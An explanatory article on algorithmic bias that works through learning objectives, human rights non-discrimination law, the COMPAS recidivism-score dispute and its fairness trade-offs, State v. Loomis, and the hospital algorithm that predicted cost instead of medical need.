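# Algorithmic bias as an existing harm and the case for training AI on human rights

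## What bias, discrimination and a learning objective are

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system works less well for some people than for others, or treats them worse, along lines such as race, sex or disability. It matters most where the system helps decide who waits for trial in jail, which patients get extra care, whose benefit claim an investigator opens or who gets a job interview. In the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, Abeba Birhane traces concern about it to the computerisation of banking in the 1950s and says it became a full academic field in the late 1990s. By then Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had sorted biased computer systems by whether the bias came from society, technical limits or the way people used the system. Wider public attention followed from about 2016, when journalists and researchers began publishing tests of systems already in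 use.

One response to algorithmic bias is to change what AI systems learn to do. Training makes a model good at whatever the training measures, which seldom includes equal treatment. Human rights law has had a norm of equal treatment since 1948, so some researchers and campaigners want that and other human rights norms to shape training. Judging this idea requires some knowledge of machine learning and law.

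### How a decision model learns

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows a loan-approval model from start to finish. The lender's team collects records of past borrowers, including their income, occupation and debts, and notes whether each one repaid. Whether a borrower repaid is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Out of 1,000 records, the team might train on 600, use 100 to choose between versions of the model and keep 300 for a final test.

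The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a person's details into a score. In this example, the score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the chance of repayment. A loss function measures how far each score is from the actual outcome. With squared error, a common choice, a score of 0.8 for someone who repaid (label 1) gives a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and the same score for someone who defaulted (label 0) gives a loss of 0.8² = 0.64. The learning objective is the average loss over all the records. Training calculates this average, shifts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats until it stops falling. Anything the lender cares about but leaves out of the objective has no effect on how training adjusts the weights.

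To turn scores into decisions, someone at the lender picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the system approves everyone above it. Raising the threshold means fewer bad loans but more refusals of people who would have repaid. Suresh and Guttag point out that applicants worry about wrongful refusals, while lenders worry about bad loans. The right threshold can't be determined from data alone, because it depends on whose losses count for more.

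### Why a low average can hide a bad result

In an invented example, a lender trains a model on the records of 100 past borrowers, 90 from one ethnic group and 10 from another whose members mostly do seasonal work. Training could produce either of two rules. One approves people with twelve unbroken months in one job, and the other approves people who worked nine months of the year in any number of jobs.

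| Rule | Errors among the 90 | Errors among the 10 | Errors among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve unbroken months | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Nine months in any jobs | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Training picks the twelve-month rule because it makes eight errors and the nine-month rule makes ten. The twelve-month rule misjudges 2% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one, while the nine-month rule would have misjudged 10% of each. Suppose the six errors in the smaller group are all people who repaid but whom the twelve-month rule would have refused. Nobody intended that, and neither rule mentions ethnicity. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change the choice, since the rules would make 80 and 100 errors. An objective that counted each error in the smaller group nine times would change it, because the weighted error total would be 56 for the twelve-month rule and 18 for the nine-month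 rule.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write the overall risk as a weighted sum, R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …, where Rₖ is the average loss in group k and αₖ is that group's share of the population. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, a nine-point increase in the small group's average loss raises the overall risk only as much as a one-point increase in the large group's. They use the term "representation disparity" for a low overall risk combined with a high loss in some small group.

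The disparity can also grow over time. In one of their simulations, two groups start with 1,000 members each and similar, high accuracy. The more errors users encounter, the faster they leave. Chance makes one group slightly smaller, and the next round of training favours the other group a little more. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the losing group remains. Their remedy is to minimise the worst loss over all populations close to the observed one, which in effect gives more weight to people the model serves badly, without anyone needing to know which group they belong to. In a trial of text autocompletion with paid online workers, this method left minority users more satisfied. The feedback loop depends on people being free to stop using the system, as they are with a speech recogniser. Defendants cannot opt out of a risk score, so any feedback in courts and benefit offices has to arise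 in some other way.

Factors other than group size can also cause disparities. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that when two groups share one predictor, the same estimation error in it can hurt one group more than the other simply because their characteristics are distributed differently.

### Where bias enters

Suresh and Guttag tell a story of two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, finds that it misses too many in women, adds more records of women and sees it improve. The other builds a model to rate job applicants from past human ratings, finds that it rates women lower, adds more records of women and sees no change. More data helped the first model because it had lacked examples, but the second had a bad label, since the human ratings already contained the raters' prejudice and adding more only repeated it. Saying "the data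 was biased" describes both cases but doesn't help fix either model.

Accurate training data can still do harm when it records past inequality. Models that learn word meanings from large bodies of text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men because the texts do. Similarly, a lending model that accurately reflects records of unequal wages will offer women smaller loans.

Bias can also come from how data is sampled. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it did worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. Lending data has a similar gap, because lenders can only learn whether people repay if they lent to them.

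Labels can be wrong because they usually stand in for something nobody can observe directly. A recorded diagnosis stands in for illness, but doctors miss some illnesses more often in some groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories where the number of mistakes counted is used to measure the quality of work. Managers who watch one factory more closely will count more mistakes there. The higher count then seems to justify watching that factory even more closely, which creates a feedback loop.

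Such a stand-in is called a proxy. An input can also be a proxy for a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, gives the example of redlining, in which banks refused loans to residents of certain neighbourhoods. The banks' rule did not mention race, but the excluded neighbourhoods had far more non-white residents than average. Deleting race from the data therefore does not remove its influence on the decisions. Žliobaitė argues that it can make things worse, because a developer who lacks the protected characteristic during training cannot control for discrimination and can only get a fair result by chance. Žliobaitė recommends using the characteristic while building the model but keeping it out of the finished model's inputs.

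Evaluation can hide these problems. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in a medical dataset, a model that is wrong about every one of them can still be 95% accurate overall. Deployment adds problems that testing the model alone would not reveal, as when courts base the length of a sentence partly on a score built to predict reoffending.

Changing the learning objective can address only part of this list. Reweighting errors can help a group whose errors have little effect on the average, but it cannot correct a label that is wrong for that group or control how a judge uses a score. Birhane reports a more basic criticism, that the phrase "algorithmic bias" makes racism or misogyny sound like a technical accident and draws attention away from the institutions that choose to use the system. Several of the cases below support the critics on that last point.

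Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocative harm deprives people of something, such as a loan, a job, a benefit or their liberty. Representational harm stereotypes or demeans them, such as when a language model repeats a slur or a cliché about a group. Representational harm can lead to allocative harm if a model that has learned a stereotype is used to rank job applicants. The documented cases below concern allocative harm, because it is easier to identify who was harmed and what they lost.

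### Non-discrimination as a human right

Whether a statistical difference in error rates amounts to discrimination is a legal question. Internationally, the starting point is the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (UDHR), which the General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948 as a "common standard of achievement". Article 2 entitles everyone to the rights in the Declaration "without distinction of any kind", and lists race, colour, sex, language, religion, opinion, origin, property, birth "or other status". Article 7 provides for equality before the law and equal protection against discrimination. The UDHR is not a treaty, but it inspired more than seventy human rights treaties.

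One of those treaties is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966 and which binds the states that join it. Article 2 obliges each state to secure the rights in the Covenant to everyone without distinction, and to provide an effective remedy when someone violates them. Article 26 goes further, according to *General comment No. 18* (1989) by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. The Committee read it as a separate right to freedom from discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate. For instance, the Covenant contains no right to housing benefit, but a state that chooses to pay it must do so without discrimination. The Committee also defined discrimination as any distinction on a listed ground with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. The word "effect"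 brings software within the definition, because a model trained on average loss has no purpose towards anyone.

Lawyers divide discrimination into direct and indirect. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. *General Comment No. 20* (2009), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, gives the example of a school that requires a birth certificate for enrolment. The rule is the same for everyone, but some ethnic minorities never received certificates. The nearest equivalents in American law are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

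Discrimination by proxy can also have victims outside the targeted group. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company metered a largely Roma district differently from other districts. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a business there, was not Roma. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's race equality directive protected her as well, because the measure disadvantaged everyone in the district on grounds of ethnic origin. A scoring model that uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity can likewise disadvantage everyone who lives in an area, whatever their own ethnicity.

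A disadvantage alone does not make a rule unlawful. Under the directive, a neutral rule is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". The UN committees require reasonable and objective grounds, and the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adds that the effects must be proportionate to the aim. The twelve-month rule above has a legitimate aim, which is to avoid bad loans. It is a suitable means for the 90, but much less so for the 10. The lender would struggle to show that the rule is necessary, since the nine-month rule works nearly as well without concentrating the errors in one group. To justify keeping the twelve-month rule, the lender would have to argue that two fewer errors in a hundred justify refusing six reliable borrowers out of ten. A real court would consider the money at stake as well as the number of errors, and might reach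 a different conclusion.

Žliobaitė expresses both ideas mathematically. To avoid direct discrimination, a model must give the same prediction to two people who differ only in the protected characteristic, a condition Žliobaitė calls the twin test. To avoid indirect discrimination, its predictions may differ between groups only as far as other characteristics justify. The formula includes a term for that justified difference, but Žliobaitė concedes that finding and defending a value for it is very hard. The legal test covers what sort of reason could justify a difference, but not how large the difference may be. This is one reason there are competing statistical measures of fairness, which the dispute over the COMPAS risk score made famous.

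The twin test is also stricter than human rights law in one respect. *General comment No. 18* states that equality does not always mean identical treatment, and that a state may have to give a disadvantaged group preferential treatment for a time. A model that deliberately corrected for past exclusion would fail the twin test but might still be lawful under the Covenant.

### What states and companies owe

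Treaties bind states. A state must not itself discriminate, and according to the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights it must also take measures, including legislation, to stop private landlords, lenders and employers from discriminating. The Committee accepts lack of money as an excuse only from a state that has made every effort to use the resources it has.

Companies do not sign human rights treaties, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give them a "responsibility to respect" rights wherever they operate. The Principles call on companies to carry out due diligence, which means looking for the harm their business may do, acting to prevent it, tracking the results and reporting on them. The Principles are not binding law, so companies have a legal duty to follow them only where a national statute creates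 one. They can still guide engineering, as in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), from the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, which draws on them to score a model by the scope, scale and likelihood of the harm it could do in a particular use. Its test case is political journalism.

Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights organisation, brought these ideas together for machine learning in the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, on 16 May 2018. It is a statement by campaigners and has no legal force of its own. It calls on states to investigate systems for discrimination before buying them and throughout their use, and it holds that states that hire contractors keep all their own obligations. It says companies should submit high-risk systems to outside audit, and should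 not deploy a system where the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce. It also says developers should correct for discrimination in the design of the model as well as in the choice of data, but it gives no method for doing so.

### Rights-based training

Rights-based training is an attempt at such a method. The term here means training in which human rights norms, including non-discrimination, help determine what a model is rewarded or penalised for. For a loan model, this could mean adding a term to the loss that grows with the gap between groups. Language models need a different approach because they produce text, for which there is rarely one correct label. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the basic technique, in which people mark a model's outputs as good or bad according to a policy, and further training makes the good kind more likely. In rights-based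 training, the policy would draw on a text such as the UDHR.

The nearest established research field is legal alignment, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. It covers all kinds of law, including traffic rules and contracts, so rights-based training is a small part of it. Both differ from ordinary practice in where their standard comes from. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026), which tests whether language models can recognise rights violations in realistic scenarios, contrasts the preferences that developers collect from people with norms that governments and others have a formal duty to uphold. The two can conflict, because a majority of raters may be content with an answer that is legally discriminatory.

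Testing of that kind measures a model without changing its weights, so it is not training, though developers can use the results to decide what to train next. Moving a threshold after training, adding a human reviewer and withdrawing a system are remedies that don't involve training either. Replacing a discriminatory label counts as training on human rights when it is done for the sake of equal treatment, because the label determines what training treats as an error.

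## The COMPAS score and the conflict between fairness measures

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score that American courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, is now called equivant. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as dangerous about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Both findings can be true because the two sides used different measures. Researchers soon proved that no score could satisfy both measures unless the two groups reoffended at the same rate or the score made no mistakes.

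COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview. The full questionnaire has 137 questions, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them identify needs and are not used in the risk score. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, lists five inputs to the scale for violent reoffending: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age and age at first arrest. Northpointe has published the inputs but keeps their weights secret.

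### The Broward County study

ProPublica used Florida's open-records law to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County sheriff's office assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as a warning of higher risk, called a "flag" below.

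The reporters matched each person to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted people as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, the period used in Northpointe's guide. They excluded traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. Two years of records were available for 7,214 people, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white.

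Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. Some critics thought a medium score was too low to count as a flag. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, the gap widened, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

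Differences in criminal record explain part of the gap. Chouldechova (2017) reanalysed the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, looking only at people who did not reoffend. The odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.72. Age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's regression, so the adjusted figures depend on how well the statistical model captures the effect of age.

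Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's handling of the data, including its use of people with less than two years of follow-up in one analysis. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* argues that this was acceptable because the analysis used a Cox regression, which takes time into account. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified a processing mistake in the two-year dataset, so the Broward figures are best read as approximate. They also describe one county more than a decade ago, and the score may work differently elsewhere.

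### Four measures on one table

The table sorts the Black and white defendants in the two-year data by their rating and by what happened next.

| | Flagged as higher risk | Rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | Black 1,369; white 505 | Black 532; white 461 |
| No new arrest | Black 805; white 349 | Black 990; white 1,139 |

Northpointe's defence rests on the flagged column. Among flagged defendants, 63% of the 2,174 Black defendants and 59% of the 854 white defendants were arrested again. This share is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Predictive parity requires the PPV to be the same for each group, and COMPAS came close. A judge could therefore give a flag about the same weight whatever the defendant's race.

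Calibration extends this idea from the flag to every score. A score is calibrated if people who receive it reoffend at the same rate in each group, so that a 3 means the same for a Black defendant as for a white one. With only the two ratings in the table, calibration would also require equal rates among defendants rated low-risk. Those rates were close but not equal, with new arrests for 35% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white ones. On the full ten-point scale, Chouldechova found COMPAS approximately calibrated by race. The two results are compatible because "low" covers four different scores, and white defendants' scores clustered towards the bottom of that range.

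COMPAS scores were not equally calibrated for men and women. ProPublica estimated that 61% of men and 48% of women with a high rating reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

ProPublica's criticism concerns the rows. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score flagged, which was 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score rated low, which was 532 out of 1,901 for Black defendants and 461 out of 966 for white defendants. Equalised odds requires each rate to be the same for both groups, and COMPAS failed this condition by a wide margin.

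Demographic parity requires the score to flag the same share of each group, regardless of what people went on to do. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones. Chouldechova considers this measure well suited to hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and few people in the COMPAS dispute argued for it.

### Why a score cannot satisfy everyone

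Chouldechova showed that the gap in error rates follows from predictive parity when groups have different reoffending rates. The proof needs only the table. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. If FNR is the false negative rate, the score correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) × N people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

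FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend and 35% of reoffenders are not flagged. Half of one group reoffends and 30% of the other does. With 1,200 people in each group, the numbers are as follows.

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.3 |
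|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Correct flags (65% of reoffenders) | 390 | 234 |
| Wrong flags (40% of all flags) | 260 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

Someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group where p is 0.5, even though the score is equally reliable for both groups and does not use race. That group has more reoffenders, so more of its members are flagged. This produces more wrong flags, which are spread over fewer non-reoffenders. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

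Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on where anyone sets the cut-off. They treat the score as a probability and ask for three things:

- Calibration within each group, in the strict sense that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend.
- The same average score in both groups for people who do not reoffend.
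- The same average score in both groups for people who do.

A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have equal reoffending rates.

A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do, and suppose each average is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its reoffending rate, p, so py + (1 − p)x = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If y is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). Only one value of p satisfies this equation, so both groups must have the same reoffending rate. If y equals 1, x must be 0, and the score is perfect.

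Neither exception offers much practical help. No one can predict crime perfectly. Where reoffending rates are equal, giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, but that score is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of scoring, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks unaided.

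### What the developer has to choose

Ordinary training favours one side of this conflict. Suppose a model cannot tell a certain set of people apart, and 40% of them reoffend. With squared error, giving them all a score of 0.4 produces an average loss of 0.24, while 0.3 or 0.5 produces 0.25. The loss is always lowest when the score matches the observed rate, so training pushes the model towards calibration. The model will be calibrated within each group only if its inputs capture the relevant differences between groups, as the result for women in Broward County illustrates. Where reoffending rates differ between groups, a developer who never thinks about fairness will therefore tend to get a model that comes close to meeting Northpointe's measure of fairness but fails ProPublica's.

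Equalizing the false positive rates requires either missing more reoffenders in one group or giving up predictive parity. In the worked example, a developer could keep 60% of flags correct and cut the higher false positive rate from 43% to 19%, but the score would then miss 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Chouldechova found much the same in the Broward data, where the false negative rate for Black defendants would have had to rise from 28% to about 70%. Without predictive parity, both groups in the example could have a false positive rate of 19% and a false negative rate of 35%, but a flag would be correct 78% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. A judge who knew that would have a reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

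Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be the best option in at least some cases, and notes that one way to do this is to use a different cut-off for each group. But then two people with the same score could get different ratings because of their race, which fails Žliobaitė's twin test and could count as direct discrimination.

The right fairness measure depends on what happens to people who are flagged as high risk. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties of two groups then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the minimum is no jail time and the maximum is twelve months, the Broward County error rates mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two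 and a half months more on average than their white counterparts, even if the score satisfied predictive parity. If a flag instead brought drug treatment or help finding work, the people with the strongest complaint would be those the score missed, and in Broward County it missed white reoffenders more often than Black ones.

Human rights law does not specify a fairness measure, but it helps narrow the choice. The Human Rights Committee's definition of discrimination covers a practice's effect on people's enjoyment of their rights. When the right at stake is liberty, the false positive rate is hard to ignore, because people who would not have reoffended can lose their liberty for no good reason. A state could still argue that its duty to protect the public gives it reasonable and objective grounds for a difference in that rate between groups. Developers can enforce whichever measure is chosen,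 but someone has to choose it, and accepting a vendor's default settings is also a choice.

### Arrests as a label

This section has so far counted a new arrest as a new crime. Chouldechova raises this as a key limitation of the analysis. According to the FBI figures cited there, the police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders never enter the records. Some people in the "no new arrest" row probably did reoffend. An arrest does not prove guilt either, so the other row may include people who committed no new crime.

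These errors would matter less if they affected all groups equally. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend. The police patrol one heavily and arrest three-quarters of its reoffenders, but arrest only half of the reoffenders in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. A model trained on those records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as 50% more likely to reoffend, and it will pass a calibration test because the test uses the same records. Equalised odds has the same weakness, because it compares error rates among people with and without arrests, and the police arrest a larger share of reoffenders in the first neighbourhood.

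Arrests also affect the inputs. The COMPAS report on Eric Loomis, the defendant in the case discussed below, listed twelve arrests as an adult or juvenile. Someone who grows up under heavier policing can collect a longer record for the same behaviour. Warren, Ballard and Anderson (2026) conclude in *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* that tools built on past arrests, charges and supervision violations tend to reproduce racial and economic disparities, citing predictive policing in Los Angeles and Chicago as examples.

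This objection weakens both sides of the 2016 dispute. It does not show how much of the difference between 51% and 39% came from policing rather than behaviour, and the Broward data cannot settle that. But it means that a developer who enforces a fairness measure on arrest data may be equalising the wrong quantities.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS came from Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence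 or whether someone should go to prison. The trial judge nevertheless cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him on the two charges to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the score had violated his right to due process. He said that Northpointe's secrecy kept him from checking the score's accuracy, that the score was based on the behaviour of a group, and that it improperly took his sex into account. An expert witness for the defence testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

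In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his record and dispute the resulting scores, even though he could not see how the software combined the answers. The trial judge had also given independent reasons for refusing probation and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

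The court did restrict future use. A judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Any sentencing report that contains a COMPAS score must also carry warnings that:

- the developer has withheld how the score weighs its factors;
- no one had yet completed a study to validate it on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
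- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's findings, published less than two months earlier, and noted that Northpointe disputed them. But Loomis had brought a due process claim, so the court did not have to decide whether unequal error rates amount to racial discrimination, or which fairness measure a score should meet. This also makes the warning about minority offenders a weak safeguard, because it alerts a judge to a possible problem without indicating how large it is or how to treat a particular defendant's score.

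Loomis's objection to the use of sex also involves the conflict described above. The Broward figures suggest that a score that doesn't adjust for sex can overstate women's risk. Adjusting for sex improves calibration but gives different scores to a man and a woman with identical records.

### Risk scores in 2025 and 2026

Severson reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions still use COMPAS for pretrial, sentencing and prison management decisions, and that outside researchers still cannot see its weights. Severson's study, a draft from January 2026, examines a New Mexico jail that uses COMPAS to assign people to security levels within 72 hours of their arrival. It covers 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024 and tests how well the assigned level predicts misconduct in the jail. It compares results by age and sex, but not by race, the subject of the 2016 dispute.

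Courts seem to have settled on roughly Wisconsin's position. In a May 2026 review for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, Warren and colleagues found that judges often treat algorithmic recommendations as advice rather than binding decisions. They recommend that agencies stop expanding risk assessment until they have reliable audits, human oversight and a way for people to seek redress. The audits should continue as long as a tool is in use and track its performance for different demographic groups.

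The Council's task force on AI followed this in September 2026 with worked examples for agencies, including one on AI tools that classify people in state prisons. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, explains that the examples neither endorse nor reject any product, because the same technology raises different questions depending on its purpose and the people it affects. This fits the mathematics of the fairness measures, since a false flag that sends someone to a stricter prison wing causes a different kind of harm from one that delays release before trial.

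Warren and colleagues go further than the Wisconsin court on transparency. They want courts to disclose when AI informs a judicial decision, and they want the defence to have full access to the tool and its reasoning. Loomis had neither the formula nor the weights behind his COMPAS score, and equivant still has not published the weights.

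## The US hospital programme that predicted cost instead of need

In the COMPAS dispute, nobody could tell how far arrests differed from actual crime. Researchers studying a score used in American hospitals could make the equivalent comparison, because they had records of both the cost of care, which the score predicted, and how ill the patients were. They found that the score gave Black patients the same ratings as considerably healthier white patients.

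Hospitals use the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the score affects millions of patients. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The algorithm's design was ordinary for the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost.

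### Equal scores, unequal illness

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year, Impact Pro scored every patient from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Race was not an input. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile as candidates for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

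The researchers measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or high blood pressure, in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated from earlier medical studies that the difference in diabetes severity implied a 30% difference in death rates.

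The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap. They swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the gap, but it is not an estimate of what a better model would achieve. The swaps used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which no model can know in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the whole increase to changing the label from cost to illness. But when Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on different labels, the share changed by much less.

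### How an accurate prediction produced the bias

Impact Pro's developer had trained it to predict cost, and its scores were close to calibrated by race on that measure. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995.

Cost was a poor measure of need because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white ones. This gap was not visible in average spending, which was higher for Black patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had more active conditions (1.9 each against 1.2).

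As a simplified example with invented prices, suppose each illness leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, while a Black patient needs five. The model correctly predicts that a Black patient with four illnesses will cost $6,400, so the hospital leaves that patient out. Every prediction is exact, so neither more data nor a better algorithm would help. Removing race from the inputs would not help either, because last year's bills and procedures already reflect the lower spending.

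Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap. Poor patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work even when they are insured, and poverty is more common among Black patients. Race can also affect spending directly, through patients' distrust of the health system or doctors' beliefs about Black patients' tolerance of pain. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

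A model can pass a fairness test and still predict the wrong quantity, as with arrests in the COMPAS data. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) also points out this risk. A developer who added a penalty for unequal errors in predicting cost would have found little to correct. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking a model against several outcomes, since a conclusion that holds for all of them is more credible. Impact Pro would have passed such a check on cost but failed it on chronic illness.

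### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. One predicted total cost, one predicted "avoidable" cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
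|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. But total cost was a questionable target even for saving money, because these programmes save mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

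Doctors' judgement did much less to raise the share of Black patients in the programme than a new label could. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random from patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index combining health and cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This was an experiment, and the researchers said their goal was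 to use the index in a future version of the product.

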